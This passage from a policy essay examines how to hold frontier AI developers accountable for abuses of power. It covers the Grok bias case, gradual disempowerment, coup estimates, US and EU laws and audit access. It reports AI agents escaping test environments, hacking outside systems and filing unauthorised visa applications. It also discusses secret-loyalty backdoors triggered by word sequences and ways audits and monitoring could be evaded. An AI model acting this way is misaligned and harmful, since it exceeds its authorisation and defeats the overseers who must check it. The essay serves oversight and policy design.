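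Newspaper owners also choose editorial lines, so a political leaning is not necessarily an abuse. The case against xAI is stronger because Musk described Grok as politically neutral while xAI was changing Grok's politics. Auditors could test Grok against that claim. xAI did correct some problems, including Grok 4 consulting Musk's views before answering. The revised prompt, quoted by The Decoder (2025), told the model to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

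Political leanings can also spread beyond the chatbot. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by its model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, and that Grokipedia had not reviewed users' edits since around April. In one example from the study, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed a law against abortion, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

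That example may overstate the overall difference. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), two earlier comparisons found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

### How people could lose power lawfully

Ordinary people could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work. If AI takes over the work, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less leverage when they vote, strike or boycott.

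For governments, Kulveit and colleagues trace this through three kinds of dependence:

- **Taxes:** A state that lives on its citizens' taxes benefits from keeping them educated and productive. If most revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.
- **Security forces:** Police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse to act against it. Automated forces might not refuse, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began.
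- **Law:** Officials and judges apply the law with some human discretion. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law could become too complex for citizens to use or challenge without AI.

Competition drives each change. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

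Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In a podcast with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives an example of relative disempowerment in which Americans keep voting and growing richer, and the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins. In this example, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone believes.

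The two accounts differ on who ends up in control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that power may pass to AI systems and institutions that no human really directs. Hadshar worries that a small group of people could gain control through deliberate seizures of power, extreme wealth and interference with other people's ability to understand events. Accountability suits Hadshar's scenario better because there would be someone to question. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every power-holder could truthfully answer that competition had left them no choice.

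### What each abuse leaves behind

Investigating a coup plot requires different records from testing a chatbot for political bias. For each abuse, the table lists the most likely evidence and the people best placed to see it.

| Abuse | Likely trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Training rules, contracts, command procedures | Legislators, courts, suppliers |
| Secret loyalty | Training data, code history, logs of internal use | Developers' staff, auditors with deep access |
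| Exclusive access | Access lists, compute allocation, results of internal tests | Staff, board members, auditors inside the company |
| Secret build-up of force | Orders for parts, machinery and electricity | Suppliers, inspectors, intelligence agencies |
| Favouring one's own products | Skewed recommendations, instructions to the model | Rivals and researchers, by testing; staff |
| Surveillance | Contracts, data transfers, search logs | Courts and inspectors, rarely the people watched |
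| Quiet political changes | Altered prompts, training instructions, changed answers | Users and journalists, by testing; staff |
| Gradual disempowerment | Trends in jobs, taxes and decisions left to AI | Statisticians, researchers, legislators |

Outsiders could test Grok because they could question it and obtain its old prompts. If xAI had made the same changes by retraining the model, reporters might still have noticed different answers. But they would have needed an older copy of the model to repeat the test, and training records to find out whether the change was deliberate. A secret loyalty would be even harder to find, because the model might behave normally in every conversation an outsider thought to try.

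Gradual disempowerment may not break any rules. An inspector could confirm every year that a ministry had followed its rules even as its officials made fewer and fewer of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the complexity of legislation, and AI's role in courts and security forces. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, so a sharp fall would be a warning, although it wouldn't identify anyone who had done wrong.

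David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", admits in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that the paper's claims are vague and hard to measure. To test whether people have lost influence, researchers must define what a group wants and estimate what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Some of Duvenaud's colleagues are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

### How strong the arguments are

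According to Forethought's April 2025 report, all three risk factors require AI far more capable than any that existed then, and open and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to deploy such systems widely. Progress in AI can quickly make a statement about capabilities out of date. A legislature can follow deployment more easily, by asking what AI systems the army has bought and who commands them.

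Forecasts of when AI might reach this level vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave even odds to the automation of all occupations only by 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust any precise date.

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, and called the number "very made up". He considered it likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as inserting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If each of those steps has a 40 per cent chance, the result is

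0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly 10. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a president might attempt a coup as well as a company. If both routes had a 16 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29 per cent.

The estimate is more useful for showing where audits might help than for predicting a coup. If audits halved the chance that a company's plan would work, the estimate for the company route would fall from 16 to 8 per cent, and fewer executives might try. Audits would do much less to stop a president who acts openly.

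Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80 per cent. This includes sudden AI takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. He would put it at only 5 to 10 per cent if he thought that a world shaped by competition among non-human beings was good in itself. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. None of these figures comes from a statistical model or a record of comparable events.

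In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson rejects the charge that this is science fiction, noting that military coups have been common where people could get away with them and that democracy is historically the exception. But coups are rare in the countries where the leading AI companies operate. The need for other people's cooperation has protected those countries, so the argument depends on whether AI would remove that need.

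Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that human ownership of AI might also protect people, because the profits would flow to the owners. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He acknowledged that he had no decisive argument that people would lose their property. Even if property rights stayed secure, they would protect most people much less than they would protect shareholders, because most people own little of any AI company.

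In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the driving force and society as largely passive. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often before a technology has had its full effect. He expects reversals and serious social conflict, which the mere prospect of very advanced AI might provoke.

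This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But neither they nor Jedlička shows whether this influence would usually defeat resistance. Jedlička also doesn't claim that conflict would end well. For resistance to work, people need to find out what is happening while they still have the leverage to change it.

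80,000 Hours says power might also remain divided if AI research doesn't accelerate sharply, if rivals catch up, or if competition gives ordinary customers access to very capable models. It warns that badly executed attempts to prevent concentration could backfire. Sharing powerful hacking tools, for instance, would weaken one group's advantage but give more people the means to cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for the smaller abuses. Grok's political changes required control of a prompt but no new capabilities. Accountability rules can start with such cases and still require the logs, access lists and training records needed to investigate a secret loyalty. If a company starts keeping those records only once a coup is technically possible, investigators may have no earlier records for comparison.

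## Name who must answer, to whom and for what

Records of an abuse are useful only if someone has to answer for what they show. Anyone writing an accountability rule must decide who answers, to whom, by what standard, and with what consequences. Governments have made very different choices on these points for frontier AI developers.

### The four choices

Usually the company must answer. A company can pay a large fine, and outsiders do not have to work out which employee made a decision. But the shareholders bear the cost, so an executive who expects to gain from a breach may go ahead anyway. Making a named executive personally accountable deals with this, although it gives executives a reason not to put their decisions in writing. A rule can also bind the business that uses a model, because that business knows what it asked the model to do and the developer may not.

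A company could answer to its own board, which can see confidential material and dismiss the chief executive in a day. However, directors owe their duties to the company, not to the people its models affect. A regulator avoids this conflict but needs staff who understand the technology, and AI companies can pay such people much more. Courts can compel evidence and award damages, usually after someone has been harmed and can prove who caused it. On the democratic account of control, legislatures and the public have the best claim to judge those who hold power, but they are often the last to learn of a problem.

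Lawmakers often use a company's own published promises as the standard it must meet. This suits a fast-changing technology because the company can update its methods without new legislation, but a company that promises little can easily comply. A fixed rule, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, is easier for a court to apply but covers only what lawmakers foresaw. Making companies pay damages for harm lets them choose their precautions, but damages would come too late after a coup.

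Consequences range from bad publicity to fines and orders to take a model off the market. Bad publicity works best when customers can leave. An order to withdraw the model is the strongest consequence, but a regulator may hesitate to issue one when hospitals depend on the model.

A legislature can also reward companies that accept scrutiny. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early version of a state bill, SB 813, that offered developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model if an approved private body had certified that model. Immunity would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also take a remedy away from anyone a certified model harmed.

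### The main arrangements compared

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has its AI Act. In the table, "large developer" means a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Arrangement | Who answers | To whom | Against what | Consequence |
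|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment, signed September 2026 | Six companies | A committee of each company's board | The company's own controls | None specified |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Emergency services office, Attorney General | The developer's own safety framework, reporting duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
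| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Companies that choose an assessment, and auditors | State agencies that oversee the auditors | State law and safety standards | No penalty for a company that stays out |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the financial regulator, Attorney General | As in SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
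| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | As in SB 53 | Emergency management agency, Attorney General | As in SB 53, plus an annual outside audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission | Legal duties, with a code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |

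President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitment's four layers. Each company should run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

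None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or tell the government what its auditor found. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps it calls for or had promised to. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the accord would not cover Microsoft when it runs an OpenAI model for a hospital.

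The accord had no deadlines until the six companies met the administration's AI task force in December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" for a board committee to meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has inspected anything.

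The other state laws are based on California's SB 53, which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of how it has assessed the risks from using its models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

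New York's legislature originally passed a tougher RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the Act close to SB 53, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to rules on financial independence. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure duties. The auditor need not judge whether the model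 is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The Act also requires large developers to disclose their owners from 2027. A private company must name everyone who holds at least 5 per cent of it, but a listed company has to name only owners of at least 50 per cent, and most listed companies have no such owner.

California's SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. According to a California State Senate press release, the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The two laws could improve the supply of competent auditors, but a developer with something to hide does not have to hire one.

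The EU's rules cover more models and carry much larger penalties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to withdraw it. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

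The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies should generally involve independent external evaluators in assessing the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

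The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate early in 2026, takes in that much in about 18 minutes, so the fine would hardly affect its finances. A fine of 3 per cent of its turnover would be $900 million, 900 times as much. If 41 per cent of abuses met a consequence, as in the earlier illustration, a $1 million fine would by itself deter only abuses worth less than about $410,000 to the company.

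The state laws were not written to prevent concentrated power. The Illinois definition of a catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It also requires the model to help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that quietly favours its owner's politics meets none of these conditions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not meet them either, since it would be obeying someone at the company that built it. The Illinois Act also excludes lawful federal government activity.

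European law comes closer, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission could therefore question a company about a model that manipulates voters, but not about the company's market share alone.

### One breach under two arrangements

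Suppose that in early 2028 a large developer finishes a model it does not plan to sell. The chief executive lets forty people use it for research on the next model and for advice on winning government contracts, and tells neither the board nor anyone outside the company.

Under the Joint Commitment, the company's internal controls should monitor the model during "training and deployment". The executive could argue that a model used only by staff has not been deployed. If the internal team disagrees, it can raise the matter with the board committee. The external auditor could do the same, but only if it knew the model existed, and the accord gives auditors no right to search for it.

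If the committee does find out about the secret use, it could order the executive to stop or persuade the full board to dismiss him. It could also decide that the use was good for the company and let it continue. The accord does not oblige the committee to tell anyone, so the matter can end with the board. The White House could threaten to cancel the company's contracts, but only if it learned of the use in some other way.

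Illinois law would get further. The Illinois General Assembly defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the company would not have to publish a transparency report. But the company's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use and explain how the company reviews its assessments before using a model extensively internally. If the executive skipped that review, the company would have broken its own framework. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The law exempts these summaries from freedom of information requests, so the public would not see them.

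The annual auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. An auditor who found the skipped review would have to describe it, and the company would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy. If the secret use began just after one audit, more than a year could pass before the public read about it. The Attorney General also gets a redacted copy and could then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. But the Act gives her no power to stop the use, and nobody else can sue under it.

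This assumes that the secret use involved a catastrophic risk. If the company had properly assessed the model and found no such risk, it could keep using the model to gain an advantage over its rivals or the government, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Neither arrangement requires a company to justify exclusive access, one of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup.

A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring developers to notify a regulator within a fixed time after staff start using a model substantially more capable than any on the market, and to say who has access to it. The regulator could keep the details confidential. Companies would object, fairly, that a leak could reveal their research progress, but the same is true of the risk summaries they already have to send.

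### When an AI agent acts

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps without asking a person to approve each one. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

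An AI agent cannot pay a fine, so someone else has to answer for what it does, usually the developer, the business that deployed it or the user who instructed it. Otherwise the people who built the agent and profited from it could avoid consequences by blaming it.

A sensible starting point is whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. If a user tells an agent to break into a rival's network, the user should answer for it. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds without a limit and loses a large sum, the shop could most easily have prevented the loss by setting one. If the agent ignores a clear limit that the shop set, the fault may lie in the model, and the developer should explain why. If more than one of them is responsible, a court can divide the damages. Responsibility is easier to assign in the testing incidents because the developer built the model, ran it and set its task.

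In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

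A larger case may test these limits. OpenAI faces a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, after one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs argue the system's autonomy is no defence. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

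Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when only the company has the logs and few people agree on what counts as reasonable care with an AI agent. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Developers object that this would discourage useful products, and that they can't control what every customer does. The second objection is a good reason to limit strict liability to risks the developer controls, such as an agent escaping from the developer's own tests. Anthropic already warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so clearer rules might help companies too.

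Liability doesn't ensure that a regulator hears about an incident. Under Illinois law, many intrusions by AI agents would not qualify as critical safety incidents. When an agent hacks another company, the incident qualifies only if someone is hurt, the damage reaches the catastrophic threshold, or the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

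The White House went further in October, when its task force told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, citing a State Department spokesman. Nobody died and no property was damaged, but a duty to report should cover unauthorised actions as well as injuries, because a harmless intrusion may reveal the same fault as a serious one.

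### Board or public oversight

Supporters of board oversight argue that directors can act faster than any regulator and can see material that would be dangerous to publish. Trump has said the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Complexity is a weak argument against public oversight, because the accord relies on outside auditors. If they can judge a company's controls, they can report to a regulator as well as to a board.

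Boards also depend on the people they are supposed to check. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can vote out directors who oppose him. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

A government may also be a poor judge. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord as OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An administration that receives such sums from the industry has a reason to go easy on it, though that does not prove the donation bought anything. The same government might use its oversight to demand favours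 from a company it dislikes. Sending each audit to the board, a regulator and a legislative committee with members from every major party would make it harder for any of them to bury the findings.

### State or federal rules

Companies often prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, and Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. A federal agency could more easily get secret intelligence about threats. A national law could also set a single deadline for reporting incidents, which is currently 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

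The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard that it calls "reverse federalism". The main difference is the Illinois audit, which a developer can use to answer questions from the other states. Illinois also allows developers to follow a federal standard instead if it is at least as strict and includes independent audits. The Joint Commitment would not qualify as written, because it doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

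Waiting for Congress could also mean having no binding rules. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked in September 2026, when Trump still opposed federal legislation. State laws are worth keeping until a federal law at least matches them. A federal law that cancelled them without replacing them would leave most American developers answering to their own boards.

### Costs to smaller firms

Rules that only large companies can afford to follow may strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, made this argument in March 2025 when he vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems, saying it would especially burden smaller firms and start-ups without large compliance departments. The bill would have reached many ordinary businesses because it covered AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans.

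Frontier laws reach far fewer. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million

At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, not counting wages or failed experiments. In Illinois, a developer that can pay this but has revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it does not need an annual audit.

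Counting the operations is harder for a small firm that adapts someone else's model. Illinois counts both the original training run and later changes toward a model's total, but defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using that much computing power. A firm that makes small changes to a large open-weight model probably falls outside the definition, though the wording leaves some doubt. The state could remove that doubt by counting only the computing power each firm uses itself.

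The revenue threshold also lets some powerful companies avoid an audit. A developer could raise billions from investors, train the most capable model in the world and keep it for its own use. It would not count as a large developer if it had no sales and no affiliate with large revenues. Legislators could exempt small firms more safely by considering spending on compute as well as revenue.

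## Open the system to inspection: records, access and protected staff

Illinois auditors will have a right to the materials they need, but they can't review logs that a company never kept. Auditors also need enough access to the system to check the company's records against it, and employees must be free to report what is missing from those records.

### Records that show who did what

For abuse of power, these four records matter most:

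| Record | What it should contain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | The data and instructions behind each version of a model, and who wrote or changed them | A secret loyalty or a deliberate political slant |
| Compute ledger | The chip-hours each job used, who started it and why | A model that nobody declared |
| Internal access list | Who can use each model, which restrictions they can switch off, and what they asked it to do | Exclusive access, or use of a model for private ends |
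| Change approvals | Who proposed, reviewed and approved each change to weights, prompts and filters | Someone bypassing review |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see many of the same things, including compute allocation records, training logs, release checklists and records of decisions. They are mainly concerned with safety and security, where it may be enough to know that a filter was off. Someone investigating an abuse of power also needs to know who switched it off and who gave the order. When xAI blamed an unauthorised modification for Grok's "white genocide" replies, an auditor with a log of prompt changes could have checked that explanation.

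Auditors can test a compute ledger with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days, which comes to 72 million chip-hours, but the jobs in its ledger add up to only 65 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 7 million chip-hours could have supplied

7 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips may have stood idle, so the auditor would also want the data centre's electricity records.

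A ledger is much less likely to expose a small change to an existing model. Research cited in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that retraining a language model on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo its safety measures. If inserting a secret loyalty takes similarly little compute, the amount would be too small to stand out in the ledger, and the auditor would have to find the change in the training history.

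Companies write their own logs, so someone could alter an entry afterwards. Engineers can make this detectable by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one, and a regulator who holds a recent fingerprint can tell that the log was changed. This method doesn't detect events that nobody logged.

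An auditor with excellent records can still examine the wrong model, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A developer may have preview versions, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Auditors can learn little about these from a clean report on the public product, so they should begin by asking for a complete list of models and comparing it with the compute ledger.

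### What each grade of access can reveal

Casper and colleagues divide access into grades according to how much of the system an auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions | Behaviour on the questions tried | Rare triggers, and the reasons for the behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Leanings too slight to change the final answer | Most of the model's internal workings |
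| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Hidden abilities and weaknesses, and some of what the model represents internally | Who shaped the model, and why |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and results of internal tests | Decisions, shortcuts and sometimes motives | Behaviour that nobody at the company noticed or wrote down |

The main weakness of black-box access is that an auditor can't test every possible input. If a model shows a secret loyalty only when its input contains a particular sequence of five words, and its vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences to try. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to the input would make a suspicious answer more likely and use this to guide the search, though it may still fail.

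Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users by answering conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as each and compare the answers, but a thousand matching pairs don't rule out a difference in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably isn't using that information. If it succeeds, the auditor has learned only that the information is there, since the model may not act on it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

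Even with complete white-box access, auditors can't tell from a model's weights who ordered a change or why. They need documents and interviews to distinguish an abuse from a mistake.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which allows testing from outside, is the minimum any informative audit needs, even if, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues, it is not enough. Black-box tests examine the actual system, work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The New York Times found Grok's political shifts largely through such tests, with the help of published prompts, whereas an auditor who had only xAI's documents might have read that Grok was neutral.

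Time and background information also limit what auditors can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice:

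- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information, perhaps for a minor update.
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information, perhaps for a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, perhaps for a step change in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result.

Charnock and colleagues designed this scale for dangerous capabilities, and it makes sense for them. It would work badly for abuse of power, because someone could insert a secret loyalty into a minor update. A regulator could deal with this by choosing some minor updates at random for deeper inspection.

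### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access determines what an auditor can examine, but readers of an audit also need to know how much to trust its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months, mostly querying one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
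| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, compute records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
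| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. AAL-3 needs reliable accounting for all of a company's compute and continuous monitoring of its models. AAL-4 also needs tamper-evident logs throughout the company and ways to check that nobody has modified the chips. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

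This is a serious problem for anyone who wants audits to check power. The two feasible levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so they work better on careless companies than on deceptive ones. They could still catch a scheming executive in an otherwise honest company, because someone who hides a project from most of the staff can't easily falsify everyone's records or control every interview. If forty people are secretly using a model, as in the earlier example, the engineers who allocate its compute may well mention it to the auditor.

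Cost is not the main obstacle to audits for the largest developers. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $3.4 million an hour, so even an AAL-4 audit might cost it only a few hours' revenue a year. A small developer would find the same bill much harder to pay.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that deep access could expose their research to rivals and their models to thieves. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues note that even the word probabilities available through grey-box access can reveal details of a model's architecture. An evaluator might also misuse a version of the model without safeguards, for example to plan a cyberattack, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

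Most of these risks depend on how auditors get access. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors send their analyses to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. The auditors can use nearly all white-box methods but can't copy the weights. They could also develop tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. Some results might still allow a clever auditor to reconstruct weights, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests.

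Auditors can review the most sensitive material in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Contracts can penalize leaks, and temporary accounts can limit each auditor to the files they need. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

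A company that can watch an auditor's tests can train its next model to pass them. Running the tests in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner, can keep the tests hidden from the company and the model hidden from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

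The case for limiting access is stronger for personal data than for trade secrets. A surveillance system's logs contain the names of the people watched, who have no say in who inspects the logs. An auditor could first check which officials ran searches and what legal grounds they gave, then read the contents of only a random sample of searches. This would protect privacy better than opening every file, though it might miss an official who invents plausible grounds.

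The security objection therefore justifies strict conditions on access but rarely a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This gives the company a reason to offer access in a secure room instead.

### Proving a property without showing the model

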